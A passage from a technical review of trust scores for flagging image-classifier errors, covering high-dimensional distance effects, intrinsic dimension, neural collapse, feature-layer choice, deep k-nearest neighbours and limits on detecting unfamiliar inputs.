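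The ranking is similar for larger models, but the results for combinations are more promising. In *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, Shin and Kim (2026) studied classifiers for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, including vision transformers, a newer design than the convolutional networks above. They report that distance-based scores developed for out-of-distribution detection are consistently worse than confidence at finding errors, often by a wide margin.

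They then built a distance score meant to capture information that confidence misses. It takes the penultimate-layer features, removes the 512 directions in which the training images vary most, and measures distance in the remaining directions (256 for a vision transformer with 768 features). The score is the distance to the 100th-nearest training image of the predicted class, counting only images that the classifier labelled correctly. Like centroid distance, it doesn't compare the predicted class with other classes.

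Shin and Kim combined this distance with confidence and ran 385 tests, each pairing one of five networks with a set of altered or unusual images. The combined score matched or beat confidence alone in 382 of them, on a measure of ranking quality that allows for the classifier's accuracy. It added little when confidence already ranked predictions well. Of two versions of the same vision transformer, the one whose confidence ranked predictions less well gained 0.42 percentage points of AUROC, and the other gained 0.08.

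Labelled examples seem to help more when the classifier has not learned from them. In *To Trust Or Not To Trust Your Vision-Language Model's Prediction*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2025) worked with models such as CLIP. CLIP classifies a picture by comparing it with phrases like "a photo of a dog" and picking the closest, so it needs no labelled pictures of the classes.

Dong and colleagues averaged the features of 16 labelled images from each class to make a prototype of that class. They then scored each prediction by adding CLIP's confidence to the new image's similarity to the predicted class's prototype. If CLIP mistakes a dog for a seaplane, the picture will probably look unlike the average seaplane, which lowers the combined score. In their example, comparing images with images separated the two concepts by a margin of 0.29, compared with 0.13 when matching images with text.

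Over 17 datasets, this method raised AUROC by 9.14% in the best case compared with existing scores. It is again only related to the trust score, since it uses one prototype per class and no ratio. Dong and colleagues also found that using the prototypes in the classification itself raised accuracy by 5.65% on average, so the labelled images evidently contained information that CLIP had not used. By contrast, a network trained on CIFAR-10 has already learned from the same images that a trust score searches for neighbours.

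## Why does the advantage shrink on images?

Four explanations are plausible. Distances may carry less information when there are many dimensions. A well-trained network may already have used all the information distances could provide. The classes may be poorly separated in the features used to measure distance. Or a dataset may have too many classes and too few examples of each.

### Distances in many dimensions

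Corbière and colleagues suggested that high dimensionality might explain why trust scores do worse on complex images, but they did not test the idea. It goes back to Beyer, Goldstein and colleagues (1999), in *When Is “Nearest Neighbor” Meaningful?*, who studied searches for the stored point closest to a query. They proved that if the spread of distances becomes negligible compared with their average as dimensions are added, the nearest and farthest of a fixed number of points end up almost equally far away. For any $\varepsilon > 0$,

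$$P\big[d_{\max} \le (1+\varepsilon)\, d_{\min}\big] \to 1$$

The effect is already strong in 20 dimensions. In their simulation with a million uniformly distributed points, the farthest point was only four times as far away as the nearest, compared with about ten million times in one dimension.

Two classes of points show what this could do to a trust score. Suppose each class is a Gaussian cloud with variance 1 in each of $D$ coordinates, and the centres of the clouds are 4 apart. The average squared distance between two points is $2D$ if they belong to the same class and $2D + 16$ if they do not. The typical distance between classes therefore exceeds the typical distance within a class by a factor of

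$$\sqrt{\frac{2D+16}{2D}} = \sqrt{1+\frac{8}{D}}$$

Distances within a class also vary at random, by about $1/\sqrt{2D}$ of their typical value.

| Dimensions | Extra distance between classes | Random spread |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 34% | 22% |
| 20 | 18% | 16% |
| 26 | 14% | 14% |
| 152 | 2.6% | 5.7% |
| 512 | 0.8% | 3.1% |
| 3,072 | 0.13% | 1.3% |

A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers. With that many dimensions, the random spread is ten times as large as the difference between the classes. The best possible classifier is still right 97.7% of the time in every row, because it uses only the position along the line joining the two centres. Straight-line distance gives that direction the same weight as each of the thousands of directions that contain only noise.

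A trust score is a ratio of the distances to the nearest stored point in each of two classes. With 5,000 stored points per class and 3,072 dimensions, the nearest point is about 4% closer than a typical one. This holds for both classes, so it hardly changes the ratio. About nine in ten trust scores would lie between 0.99 and 1.01, and a nearest-neighbour classifier would be right only about 60% of the time.

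Extra dimensions make distances less reliable here because only one direction separates the classes. If the centres differed by 1 in every coordinate, the extra distance between classes would be 22% in any number of dimensions. The random spread would still shrink as dimensions were added, so distances would become more reliable.

Beyer and colleagues describe similar exceptions to their own result. Nearest neighbours stay meaningful when every query falls inside one of several well-separated clusters, which they call the ideal case for classification. Nearest neighbours also stay meaningful when the data have few underlying dimensions. In their simulation, points on a flat plane behaved like two-dimensional data even when each point had 100 coordinates.

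### How many dimensions do images have?

The second exception may apply to photographs, because neighbouring pixels are related and most combinations of pixel values look like static. Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, estimated the intrinsic dimension of several image collections. Their method relies on how quickly neighbours accumulate around a point. If the density is constant nearby, the number of neighbours within distance $r$ grows like $r^d$, where $d$ is the intrinsic dimension. With $T_j$ as the distance to the $j$th nearest neighbour, the estimate at one point is

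$$\hat d = \left[\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j=1}^{k-1}\log\frac{T_k}{T_j}\right]^{-1}$$

With $k=2$, the estimate is about 10 if the second neighbour is 10% farther away than the first, and about 25 if it is only 4% farther away. Pope and colleagues combined such estimates over many images, using values of $k$ from 3 to 20. As a check, they generated dog pictures with a network that turns a list of numbers into a picture. When they let only ten of those numbers vary, the estimate settled near 10.

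The table compares their results with the trust score's deficit in the 2019 tests by Corbière and colleagues, using convolutional networks.

| Dataset | Numbers per image | Estimated intrinsic dimension | Points of AUROC by which the trust score trailed confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 7–13 | 0.4 |
| SVHN | 3,072 | 9–19 | 1.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 3,072 | 11–23 | 1.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 13–26 | 3.1 |

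The deficit rises with intrinsic dimension, as this explanation predicts. But four datasets would fall in this order by chance one time in 24, and in the later five-run averages the deficits on MNIST and SVHN were both tiny and in the opposite order. The dimension estimates are also for pixels, while trust scores for images are usually computed from a network's activations.

The estimates are probably also too low. *Your diffusion model secretly knows the dimension of the data manifold* (2022) tested the same method on artificial images with 100 degrees of freedom and got values between 34 and 40. The paper proposed using a diffusion model instead, which is a network trained to remove noise from images. The network's correction to a slightly noisy image points back towards the manifold of real images, so counting the directions that these corrections leave out gives the manifold's dimension.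 For MNIST, the new estimates ranged from 66 for the digit 1 to 152 for the digit 9, compared with 13 or 14 from the older method.

An independent check supported the larger estimates. When the researchers compressed the digits with an autoencoder, the reconstruction error was still falling steeply at 14 coordinates and levelled off around the diffusion model's estimate.

Later work has confirmed that the estimates are biased low, but has not settled the true values. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) sampled 5,000 points at a time from balls of known dimension. Two popular estimators, including the one Pope and colleagues used, gave values that were too low, and the error grew with the true dimension. The number of recorded coordinates had little effect on the error. In *Intrinsic Dimension Estimation for Radio Galaxy Zoo using Diffusion Models*,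 Font-Quer Roset, Mohan and Scaife (2025) also got much larger values from a diffusion model than from older methods, for radio images of galaxies.

Other results are lower. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) applied eight methods to MNIST's images of the digit 1. Seven gave values between about 8 and 15, and the eighth gave 85. For CIFAR-10, *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality* (2024) reported an estimate of 10.8, although it too used a diffusion model. The intrinsic dimension of these images is therefore far below the number of pixels, but it is uncertain whether it is nearer 10 or 100. In the Gaussian example, distances work fairly well in 10 dimensions and poorly in 100.

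A high intrinsic dimension also makes learning harder for the network. Pope and colleagues trained classifiers to tell two dog breeds apart in generated pictures with 16, 32, 64 or 128 free inputs. With more free inputs, the network needed more training pictures to reach a given error rate. Enlarging the pictures without adding free inputs had little or no effect. A high intrinsic dimension can therefore make both the trust score and the classifier's confidence less reliable, so it explains the trust score's deficit only if it harms the trust score more.

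### Why the number of coordinates is not enough

The first negative results came from trust scores computed on a network's features rather than on pixels. Jiang and colleagues got similar results using the 512 coordinates of the layer before the logits, the same layer reduced to 20 coordinates by PCA, and the logits themselves, which number only ten for CIFAR-10.

If 512 coordinates had been the main problem, cutting them to 20 should have helped. In the Gaussian example, the same cut raises the extra distance between classes from 0.8% to 18%, as long as the direction that separates them is kept. PCA keeps the directions in which the data vary most, and in a trained network those usually include the ones that separate the classes.

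Earlier studies cited by Pope and colleagues also found that a network's activations have a low intrinsic dimension, which decreases in the late layers. Distance concentration is a good reason not to compute trust scores from pixels, but a much weaker explanation for the disappointing results with learned features.

### Does distance repeat what the network has learned?

Jiang and colleagues also ran an experiment that held the dimension fixed. They trained a neural network on Digits, a dataset of handwritten digits, and compared the trust score with the network's confidence at several stages of training, averaging 20 runs for each stage. As the network became more accurate, the trust score's lead over confidence shrank but did not disappear. They concluded that the trust score adds less information when the model is better.

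Only the network changed from stage to stage. The images and classes stayed the same, and so did the distances to the stored examples, because they were computed from the images, not from the network.

Suppose, for example, that a nearest-neighbour classifier gets 30 of 1,000 digits wrong and a partly trained network gets 200 wrong, including 20 on which both give the same wrong answer. Suppose also that one of the two is right whenever they disagree. They then disagree on 190 digits, and the network is wrong on 180 of those, so a low trust score is strong evidence of an error. After more training, the network also gets only 30 wrong, and both still give the same wrong answer on 20. They now disagree on 20 digits, and the network is wrong on only half of them. The 20 errors it shares with the nearest-neighbour classifier, two thirds of its total, have trust scores above 1.

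The overlap can increase when the distances come from the network's own activations. In 2020 Papyan, Han and Donoho described neural collapse, which occurs when training continues after a network classifies nearly all its training data correctly. The penultimate-layer activations of each class shrink towards the class mean. The class means end up equally far from one another, and the last layer's weights for each class line up with that class's mean.

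The algebra shows what complete collapse would do to a trust score. Let $h$ be the penultimate-layer activations of a new image and $\mu_c$ the mean for class $c$, both measured from the overall average. All the means have the same length, and the logit for class $c$ is $z_c = s\,\mu_c \cdot h$ for some positive constant $s$. The squared distance from the image to class $c$ is then

$$\|h-\mu_c\|^2 = \|h\|^2 + \|\mu_c\|^2 - \frac{2}{s}\,z_c$$

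The first two terms are the same for every class, so the class with the largest logit is always the closest. The network's prediction therefore always matches the nearest-neighbour prediction, and the trust score can never fall below 1. The score depends only on the two largest logits and the length of $h$, so it mostly rearranges numbers the network has already used to compute its confidence.

Real networks collapse only partly. For a network that fits its training data almost perfectly, Gogulapati reports a rank correlation of about 0.39 on CIFAR-10 between centroid distance and confidence-based scores, where 1 would mean that they ranked the images identically and 0 that their rankings were unrelated. Gogulapati suggests that this overlap is one possible reason why distance did not help, and that the part of distance not shared with confidence may be mostly noise.

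The second part of the explanation is needed because the trust score does worse than confidence on CIFAR-10, whereas redundancy alone would make the two equally good at finding errors. In Gogulapati's test, the 5,000 images with the highest confidence included 8 errors, while the 5,000 closest to their predicted class's centroid included 48. Some misclassified images are evidently close to the centroid of the wrong class. The network's most common mistakes were classifying dogs as cats (67 images) and cats as dogs (66 images). If the network gives a dog activations typical of a cat, the nearest stored images will also be cats, and the trust score will be high even though the prediction is wrong.

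Harikumar and Rana (2025), in *TRUST*, draw a more hopeful conclusion from neural collapse. They assume that each class forms several tight clusters, and argue that distance from the nearest cluster should therefore measure uncertainty well. They locate that cluster by altering the input slightly until the network is nearly certain of its original prediction. Their score is the similarity between the network's activations before and after the change.

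They report that this ranks predictions better than standard uncertainty measures on several image datasets, so distances between a trained network's activations may still be useful. But the network itself determines where the cluster is, so the method lacks the independent comparison with labelled examples that a trust score is meant to provide. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether collapse harms trust scores.

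### Classes that distance separates poorly

Bernhardt and colleagues suggested almost the opposite explanation for medical images, that the classes are poorly separated, after seeing more overlap between classes on the two datasets where the trust score did badly. Poor separation has much the same effect as high dimension. In the Gaussian example with 20 dimensions, moving the centres from 4 apart to 2 apart cuts the extra distance between classes from 18% to 5%. Keeping them 4 apart but using 80 dimensions gives the same 5%. Low contrast between distances is therefore not enough to tell which of the two is responsible.

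The trust score does worse than confidence when a boundary can separate classes that can't be told apart by distance. Overlap alone doesn't explain the gap, because a good network should have low confidence where two classes really mix, and that would flag many of the errors.

A classifier can separate two long, thin classes perfectly even when an input's nearest stored point belongs to the wrong class. Suppose class A lies along a horizontal line, with stored points at (0,0), (10,0) and (20,0), and class B lies just above it, with stored points at (5,1) and (15,1). A classifier that draws a boundary halfway between the lines makes no mistakes. But an input at (5,0), which belongs to class A, is 5 away from the nearest stored point of A and 1 away from the nearest stored point of B, so the correct prediction gets a trust score of 0.2. If the stored points of A were only 1 apart, the score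 would be at least 2.

Separation can also differ between training images and new ones, so one network can show both neural collapse and poor separation. Corbière and colleagues' CIFAR-100 network classified about 96% of its training images correctly but only 66% of the images they held out for validation. Its activations fit the labels of the training images far better than those of new images. A new image can therefore land near a tight cluster of the wrong class, and this can't be predicted from how neatly the training images cluster.

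Storing labelled images that the network was not trained on might help. Corbière and colleagues tried something similar with ConfidNet, their trained error detector. Training it on a small held-out set, 10% of the data, instead of the network's own training images made it worse on five of six tests and slightly better on CIFAR-100, where the gap between training and validation accuracy was wide. That gain is in the expected direction, but at only 0.2 points of AUPR-Error it is weak evidence at most.

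### Few examples and many rivals

CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class, a tenth as many as CIFAR-10. The trust score also compares each prediction with 99 other classes, any of which could happen to contain a close match.

With fewer examples, the nearest one tends to be farther away. In $d$ dimensions, the distance to the nearest of $n$ points shrinks roughly as $n^{-1/d}$. With an intrinsic dimension of 23, the top of Pope and colleagues' range for CIFAR-100, using 500 images instead of 5,000 increases that distance by about 11%. Much of the increase cancels out because the other classes are equally sparse.

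The number of rivals does not cancel out. Consider an image in a region where all 100 classes are equally common. The predicted class has 500 stored images and the others have 49,500 between them, so a typical trust score is about

$$\left(\frac{500}{49{,}500}\right)^{1/d}$$

This is 0.10 in two dimensions and 0.82 in 23. The same calculation for CIFAR-10, with nine rivals and 26 dimensions, gives 0.92.

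Lowering the scores harms the ranking only if some fall by a larger factor than others. CIFAR-100 includes oaks, maples and willows, so a correctly labelled oak is close to several other classes, while a rocket is close to few. The oak can therefore get a lower score than an object that the network has mistaken for a rocket.

The results so far do not suggest that the number of classes is the main problem. The trust score's AUROC deficit was about half as large on CIFAR-100 as on CIFAR-10, even though CIFAR-100 has ten times as many classes. On tabular data, trust scores did better on datasets with six or more classes. But the effect of class count remains uncertain, because the two CIFAR networks had very different error rates and Jiang and colleagues considered CIFAR-100 their clearest failure.

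### Experiments that could separate the explanations

The redundancy explanation has the most direct support, because the Digits experiment changed the network's training while keeping the data fixed. But Jiang and colleagues did not measure neural collapse, and their result could simply mean that the errors left after long training are hard for any method to find. Their comparison of feature sets tests the effect of dimension indirectly. The evidence for poor separation comes mainly from visual maps of six medical datasets, and the evidence for class count comes from comparisons between datasets that also differ in other ways.

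A better test would change one cause at a time and compare the trust score with the same network's confidence at each step:

| What to change | What to keep the same | Result that would support the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The number of free inputs to an image generator | Classes, image size and, by adding training data, the network's accuracy | **Dimension:** the trust score falls further behind as free inputs increase |
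| The length of training, with distances measured both in the network's own activations and in those of a second, fixed network | Images, classes and stored examples | **Neural collapse:** the trust score loses more ground in the network's own activations |
| Whether the stored images are ones the network trained on or ones it has never seen | The network and the number of stored images | **Poor separation of new images:** unseen images give better scores |
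| The number of stored CIFAR-10 images per class, from 500 to 5,000 | The network and test images | **Sparse data:** the deficit shrinks as the number increases |
| Whether scores use CIFAR-100's 100 classes or its 20 broader groups | The network, the images and the errors counted, which would be only those between groups | **Many rivals:** using 20 groups reduces the deficit |

In the second experiment, a similar loss in both sets of activations would suggest that the remaining errors are hard to detect with any kind of distance. The last two experiments need no new training because they change only which stored images the trust score searches or how it groups their labels.

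## How much does the choice of feature layer matter?

The same prediction can get a high trust score in one set of coordinates and a low one in another. Late layers of a network have generally worked better than early ones, but the last two give similar results. How the network learned its features may matter more than which late layer the user picks.

### What the coordinates measure

Pixel distance adds up the differences in colour or brightness at each point of two images. It does not depend on the classifier, but two photographs of the same object can be far apart because the light changed or the object moved slightly. An autoencoder's code is learned without labels and keeps what is needed to redraw the image, including the background. A classifier's penultimate layer keeps mostly what helped the network separate its training classes.

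The logits contain only one score per class. In the CIFAR-10 network that Jiang and colleagues used, 512 features feed into ten logits, so images' features can differ in at least 502 directions without changing the logits. Two images with identical logits have the same confidence, and they also have the same trust score if distances are measured between logits.

To see how much the coordinates can change, suppose we describe each photograph by its brightness, from 0 to 10, and a score for how pointed the animal's ears are, from 0 to 2. The stored data are one cat at (8, 2) and one dog at (2, 0). A network trained to tell cats from dogs has learned to divide brightness by ten and leave the ear score unchanged.

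| Input | Position | Prediction | Nearest stored animal and trust score, original coordinates | Nearest stored animal and trust score, network's coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat in dim light | (3, 2) | cat, right | dog, 0.45 | cat, 4.0 |
| Dog in bright light | (7, 0) | dog, right | cat, 0.45 | dog, 4.0 |
| Dog with pointed ears in dim light | (2, 2) | cat, wrong | dog, 0.33 | cat, 3.3 |

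The nearest neighbours of the first two inputs swap when the coordinates change, which removes two false alarms. But the third input is a real error, and the trust score misses it in the network's coordinates because the network relies on ear shape and places this dog among the cats. The score flags the error in the original coordinates only because the stored dog also happens to be in dim light. The margin assumption behind Theorem 4 can also hold in one set of coordinates and fail in another.

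### The 2018 paper's two answers

The published paper by Jiang and colleagues is inconsistent about the choice of layer. In the related-work section, they write that trust scores generally work better with layers closer to the output. But in their image experiments, they found little difference between using the logits, the fully connected layer before them, and that layer reduced to 20 dimensions by PCA.

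An experiment in the paper's first public version, from May 2018, explains the first statement. Jiang and colleagues computed trust scores from ten layers of InceptionV3, a network that classifies ImageNet photographs. They fitted the score on 10,000 images from 20 classes and tested it on 4,000. Deeper layers generally gave higher precision, both for finding correct predictions and for finding errors. They attributed this to early layers detecting simple features such as edges, which later layers combine into something closer to the content of the picture.

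A NeurIPS reviewer of the submission by Jiang and colleagues called this a "cool experiment" but suspected that the score depends heavily on the geometry of the space. The published version replaces the experiment with the tests on MNIST, SVHN and the two CIFAR datasets. It includes the general conclusion about layers, which is not in the first version's related-work section, but omits the main evidence for it.

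The two results are compatible. The InceptionV3 test compared layers from early to late, while the published tests compared only layers at the end of the network. Trust scores could improve a great deal from the early layers to the later ones and then level off.

Jiang and colleagues report the InceptionV3 result only in plots, so the size of the gain is unclear. They also used PCA to reduce the ImageNet data to 20 dimensions. An early layer of InceptionV3 has hundreds of thousands of activations, so this reduction probably discards more useful information there than it does near the output. Some of the advantage of deeper layers may therefore come from the compression.

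Later studies have tended to use the penultimate layer without testing others. Bernhardt and colleagues did so for medical images. Kaur and colleagues did so for ImageNet and Places365, a collection of photographs of places, with straight-line distance and no filter. They also found that a higher trust score goes loosely with a better rank for the true class among the network's class probabilities. The rank correlation, for which −1 would be a perfect match, was −0.53 on ImageNet, −0.43 on Places365, and −0.29 on a version of Places365 in which some classes have very few images.

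### Using every layer at once

Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, avoided the choice by searching for neighbours in all the layers. For each layer, their method finds the 75 training examples whose activations are most similar to the new input's. It then counts how many of these neighbours, over all layers, do not have a candidate label $j$:

$$\alpha(x,j) = \sum_{\text{layers } \lambda} |\{i \in \Omega_\lambda : i \ne j\}|$$

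Here $\Omega_\lambda$ is the list of neighbours' labels in layer $\lambda$. The method compares this count with the counts for a separate calibration set, where each example's count is computed using its true label. The candidate label's support is the share of calibration examples with a count at least as high. The method predicts the label with the most support, and that support is the prediction's credibility.

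Suppose a network's four layers give 300 neighbours in total, and 270 of them are stop signs. The count for "stop sign" is 30, the number of neighbours that are not stop signs. If 170 of 850 calibration images have a count of 30 or more, the support for "stop sign" is 20%.

The neighbours classified images about as well as the networks did. Their accuracy was 99.1% on MNIST (99.2% for the network), 90.9% on SVHN (90.6%) and 93.6% on a set of German traffic signs (93.4%). When two classifiers are equally accurate, each is wrong in at least half of their disagreements, so a disagreement here would be a good reason to check the prediction.

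Papernot and McDaniel also found that neighbours come from many classes in early layers and that their labels become more uniform towards the output, which fits the InceptionV3 result. But early layers can hold evidence that is lost in later ones. In one test, they made small changes to traffic signs to fool the network, which then classified only 3.0% of them correctly. The neighbour method classified 74.5% correctly, because many neighbours in the early layers still belonged to the true class. Against another attack, the neighbour method classified only 13.6% correctly, compared with 6.5% for the network. Such changes make the neighbours more mixed even in the early layers, and the effect builds up from layer to layer until the network's prediction changes. Ordinary mistakes may not affect the early layers in this way.

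The study gives every layer the same weight and does not test subsets of layers, so it is unclear which layers helped. It also reports no AUROC for ordinary errors. In its plots, the network's confidence matched accuracy more closely than credibility did, although nearly all the confidence values were above 0.8 and credibility was more spread out.

Some of the apparent errors came from the data rather than the method. Papernot and McDaniel looked at images for which the method gave high credibility to a label other than the recorded one, and found digits that were ambiguous or mislabelled, such as a 4 recorded as a 9.

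### Features learned without labels

An autoencoder can learn features without using the class labels. In Seldon's MNIST example, the classifier is a single softmax layer on the pixels, with 88.6% accuracy, and the trust score uses distances between the autoencoder's 64-number codes for the digits. When accuracy was averaged over two random splits of the data, predictions above a given trust-score percentile were usually more accurate than predictions above the same confidence percentile.

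This is weak evidence for autoencoders, because the example doesn't test pixel distances for comparison and trust scores tend to do well with a classifier this simple.

Shin and Kim's comparison is more informative. Besides their own method, they tested the trust score on ImageNet classifiers, using 77 sets of altered or unusual images. One classifier was built on DINOv2, a network that learned its features from images without class labels. The table gives the average AUROC. For the trust score on ResNet-50, Swin-B and DINOv2, this is a weighted average of their reported results for groups of images.

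| Network | How it learned its features | Trust score | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | With labels | 78.4% | **83.9%** |
| ViT-B/16 | With labels | 82.6% | **85.4%** |
| EfficientNet-B4 | With labels | 80.7% | **83.2%** |
| ConvNeXt-B | With labels | 83.6% | **85.3%** |
| Swin-B | With labels | 82.7% | **83.0%** |
| DINOv2 | Without labels | **85.4%** | 85.2% |

On the five networks trained with labels, the trust score matched or beat confidence on AUROC in only 17 of 385 tests. On DINOv2, it was slightly ahead on average, leading on noisy and blurred images but trailing on artistic renditions of objects.

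The most useful comparison is between DINOv2 and ViT-B/16. Both are vision transformers with 768 features, their accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images is similar (83.8% and 84.5%), and their confidence ranks predictions about equally well. But the trust score is almost 3 points better on DINOv2. Neural collapse would explain this, because DINOv2's features were learned without class labels and so cannot collapse around them.

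One network is not enough to settle the question, especially since DINOv2 also learned from different images. The trust score can also come close to confidence on networks trained with labels. On altered CIFAR-100 images, it trailed confidence by 0.8 points with one ordinary convolutional network and led by 0.1 with another. Still, DINOv2 is one of the few cases where a trust score has kept up with confidence on photographs.

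### Fewer dimensions and other distances

PCA did little harm in the 2018 tests, and Shin and Kim's experiments suggest that the directions it keeps contain some information about errors. Their distance score leaves out the directions in which the features vary most, which are the ones PCA would keep. On ViT-B/16, its AUROC fell from 76.6% without the top 256 directions to 74.7% without the top 512. But when they combined the score with confidence, the number of directions removed changed the average AUROC by at most 0.2 points on any of the five networks trained with labels.

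The directions in which the features vary most therefore seem to contain information that confidence already provides. A trust score computed from the first 20 principal components may work about as well alone as one computed from the whole layer, but add less when combined with confidence.

The reduction method mattered little. With Shin and Kim's distance score, PCA and two kinds of autoencoder scored within 0.2 points of one another. A sparse autoencoder did about 2 points worse. It describes each image with a different small selection of features, so two images of the same class can share few features, which makes the distance between them less meaningful.

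Another choice is between straight-line (Euclidean) distance and cosine distance, which is based on the angle between two lists of features and ignores their lengths. The two are closely related. As *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors* (2019) points out, they are equivalent once every list is scaled to length 1. If $u$ and $v$ have length 1 and the angle between them is $\theta$, then

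$$\|u-v\|^2 = 2(1-\cos\theta)$$

A trust score that uses the cosine distance $1-\cos\theta$ is therefore the square of the Euclidean trust score on the scaled features. A score of 3 becomes 9 and a score of 0.5 becomes 0.25, but the order of the predictions stays the same. The density filter also keeps the same points, so any change in the ranking comes from scaling the features.

Scaling features to unit length removes differences in length, which can be irrelevant or informative. The features (0.3, 0.2) and (3, 2) point in the same direction, so they get the same cosine trust score. If they were the logits of a two-class network, its confidence would be 52% for the first and 73% for the second.

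There seems to be no published test of cosine against Euclidean distance for trust scores, but Shin and Kim tested a related score with and without scaling. That score uses Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how much the features vary and how they vary together. Scaling raised its AUROC from 50.4% to 65.6% on ViT-B/16 but lowered it from 82.2% to 81.2% on ConvNeXt-B and from 80.2% to 78.3% on EfficientNet-B4. The better choice depends on the network, so both are worth trying.

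### Shared mistakes or a poorer fit

Features from the classifier under test suit the task, but its mistakes can affect the trust score through them, as with the dog with pointed ears. A separate encoder, a network that only turns images into features, is less likely to make the same mistakes, but it may ignore details that matter for the task. For example, an encoder trained on everyday photographs may have learned little about the faint shadows that distinguish one chest X-ray from another.

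Suppose a classifier gets 50 of 1,000 images wrong, and a user checks every prediction with a trust score below 1. The table compares three made-up sets of features. We assume the classifier and the nearest-neighbour search give the same wrong answer when both are wrong about an image.

| Features | Nearest-neighbour errors | Errors shared with the classifier | Classifier errors flagged | Correct predictions flagged |
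|---|---|---|---|---|
| The classifier's own | 52 | 45 | 5 | 7 |
| Independent, poor fit | 150 | 10 | 40 | 140 |
| Independent, good fit | 60 | 10 | 40 | 50 |

With the classifier's own features, the user checks 12 images and finds 5 errors. With the poorly fitting independent features, the user finds 40 errors but checks 180 images, which could be worthwhile if errors are dangerous and checks are quick. With the well-fitting independent features, the user finds as many errors by checking half as many images. These features are accurate enough that a user who could change the classifier might want to build them into it. The hospital cannot change the classifier, and if its vendor does not reveal the network's activations, it cannot use the classifier's own layers either. A separate encoder is then the natural choice.

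Some evidence suggests that a separate model adds information. *CAFD* (2026) uses three kinds of evidence to look for a network's errors: the network's outputs, distances to training examples, and concepts that a separate vision-language model finds in the image. In a logistic regression on all three, the concepts and distances had larger coefficients than the network's outputs. Coefficients depend on how the inputs are scaled and how much they overlap, so this order is only a rough guide to how useful each input is.

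Separate encoders may not fail independently, though. *CANDOR* (2026) examines encoders for medical images before anyone trains a classifier on their features. For each image, it compares the nearest examples that have a given finding with the nearest that do not. According to the paper, combining encoders can correct fewer errors if they fail on the same images. For example, two networks trained on similar scans may overlook the same faint fracture.

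*CANDOR* compares only images acquired in the same way. A hospital could do the same for a trust score by searching only stored scans from the same type of machine. Otherwise, the nearest scan may be the closest match in contrast rather than in disease.

### Choosing a layer on held-out data

Choosing a feature layer requires labelled examples that are neither in the classifier's training data nor among the stored points. They should resemble the inputs the system will receive. The user chooses the layer using some of the examples and tests the choice on the rest.

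Comparing a few candidates is enough. For a network whose activations are available, these could be the penultimate layer with and without scaling to length 1, a somewhat earlier layer, and a separate encoder. The comparison should also include the classifier's confidence, because it may be at least as good as every trust score. The main measure should be the error rate among accepted predictions at the user's planned acceptance rate. AUROC is a useful second measure because it compares every right prediction with every wrong one.

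Two other measures help explain the results. The accuracy of a nearest-neighbour classifier on a layer's features shows how well they fit the task, and the share of the original classifier's errors that it repeats shows how independent the features are of that classifier. If the nearest-neighbour classifier is accurate but repeats most of those errors, trust scores computed from that layer will raise few false alarms but miss most errors.

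The number of errors limits how small a difference between layers the user can detect. With 50 errors among 1,000 examples, an AUROC of about 85% has a standard error of roughly 3 points. With 500 errors among 10,000 examples, it is roughly 1 point. Comparing two layers on the same examples reduces the noise, because both rank the same errors. The user can draw many random samples of the examples with replacement and count how often each layer has the higher AUROC. If neither is consistently higher, the layer that takes less compute is the sensible choice.

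The winning candidate's result on the first part of the data tends to be too good because luck helps decide which candidate comes first, so the second part gives a fairer estimate. If the vendor later updates the classifier, its activations change, and a trust score based on them needs new stored features and a new test. Features stored from a separate encoder remain valid, but the user still has to repeat the test because the new classifier will make different errors.

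## Does a trust score detect inputs unlike the training data?

A trust score does not reliably detect unfamiliar inputs because it is a ratio of distances, which shows which class is closer but not how far away the classes are. An input far from all the training data gets a score near 1, just like an ordinary input halfway between two classes. An input moderately far outside its predicted class can even get a high score.

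### What the ratio leaves out

Suppose class A consists of the four corners of the square from (0,0) to (1,1), and class B of the four corners of the square from (5,0) to (6,1). A classifier predicts B for each of these inputs:

| Input | Where it lies | Distance to A | Distance to B | Trust score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5.5, 0.5) | In the middle of B | 4.53 | 0.71 | 6.4 |
| (8, 0.5) | Outside both classes, beyond B | 7.02 | 2.06 | 3.4 |
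| (3, 0.5) | Halfway between the classes | 2.06 | 2.06 | 1.0 |
| (4, 100) | Far from both classes | 99.05 | 99.01 | 1.0 |

The score does not distinguish the distant input at (4, 100) from the borderline one at (3, 0.5). It also makes (8, 0.5) look safe, although no training example is nearby. A user who accepts scores above 2 would accept predictions of B as far out as about (11, 0.5), which is five class widths beyond the edge of B.

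The same thing happens with any classes that fit inside a ball. Let $R$ be the radius of the ball and $r$ the distance from its centre to the input. By the triangle inequality, every stored point is between $r-R$ and $r+R$ away from the input. The numerator and denominator of the trust score both lie in that range, so for $r > R$

$$\frac{r-R}{r+R} \le \xi \le \frac{r+R}{r-R}$$

Both bounds approach 1 as $r$ grows. The score must lie between 0.82 and 1.22 at ten times the radius, and between 0.98 and 1.02 at a hundred times.

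A threshold of 1.5 would therefore send very distant inputs to a person along with the borderline ones, while a threshold of 0.8 would accept them all. Neither threshold would flag the input at (8, 0.5).

Theorem 4 gives little assurance about inputs unlike the training data. It implies nothing about scores close to 1, so it does not cover very distant inputs. At (8, 0.5) it could imply agreement with the Bayes-optimal classifier, but only if the margin assumption holds in a region without training data, where nobody can check it. If the input belongs to a class missing from the training data, even the Bayes-optimal classifier will label it incorrectly.

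Other scores keep the absolute distance. The Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class, roughly the number of standard deviations from its mean, is 0 at (5.5, 0.5), 5 at (8, 0.5) and 199 at (4, 100). The k-th-nearest-neighbour distance is the distance to the $k$th closest stored point of any class. With $k=2$, it is 0.71, 2.06 and 99 for the same inputs. Both scores are much higher for the distant input (4, 100), but they give (3, 0.5) the same value as (8, 0.5), so they do not show that (3, 0.5) is ambiguous between two known classes. Neither score depends on whether the classifier predicts A or B. The trust score's denominator is itself an absolute distance, so a user of trust scores can get one without extra computation.

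### When a network hides the difference

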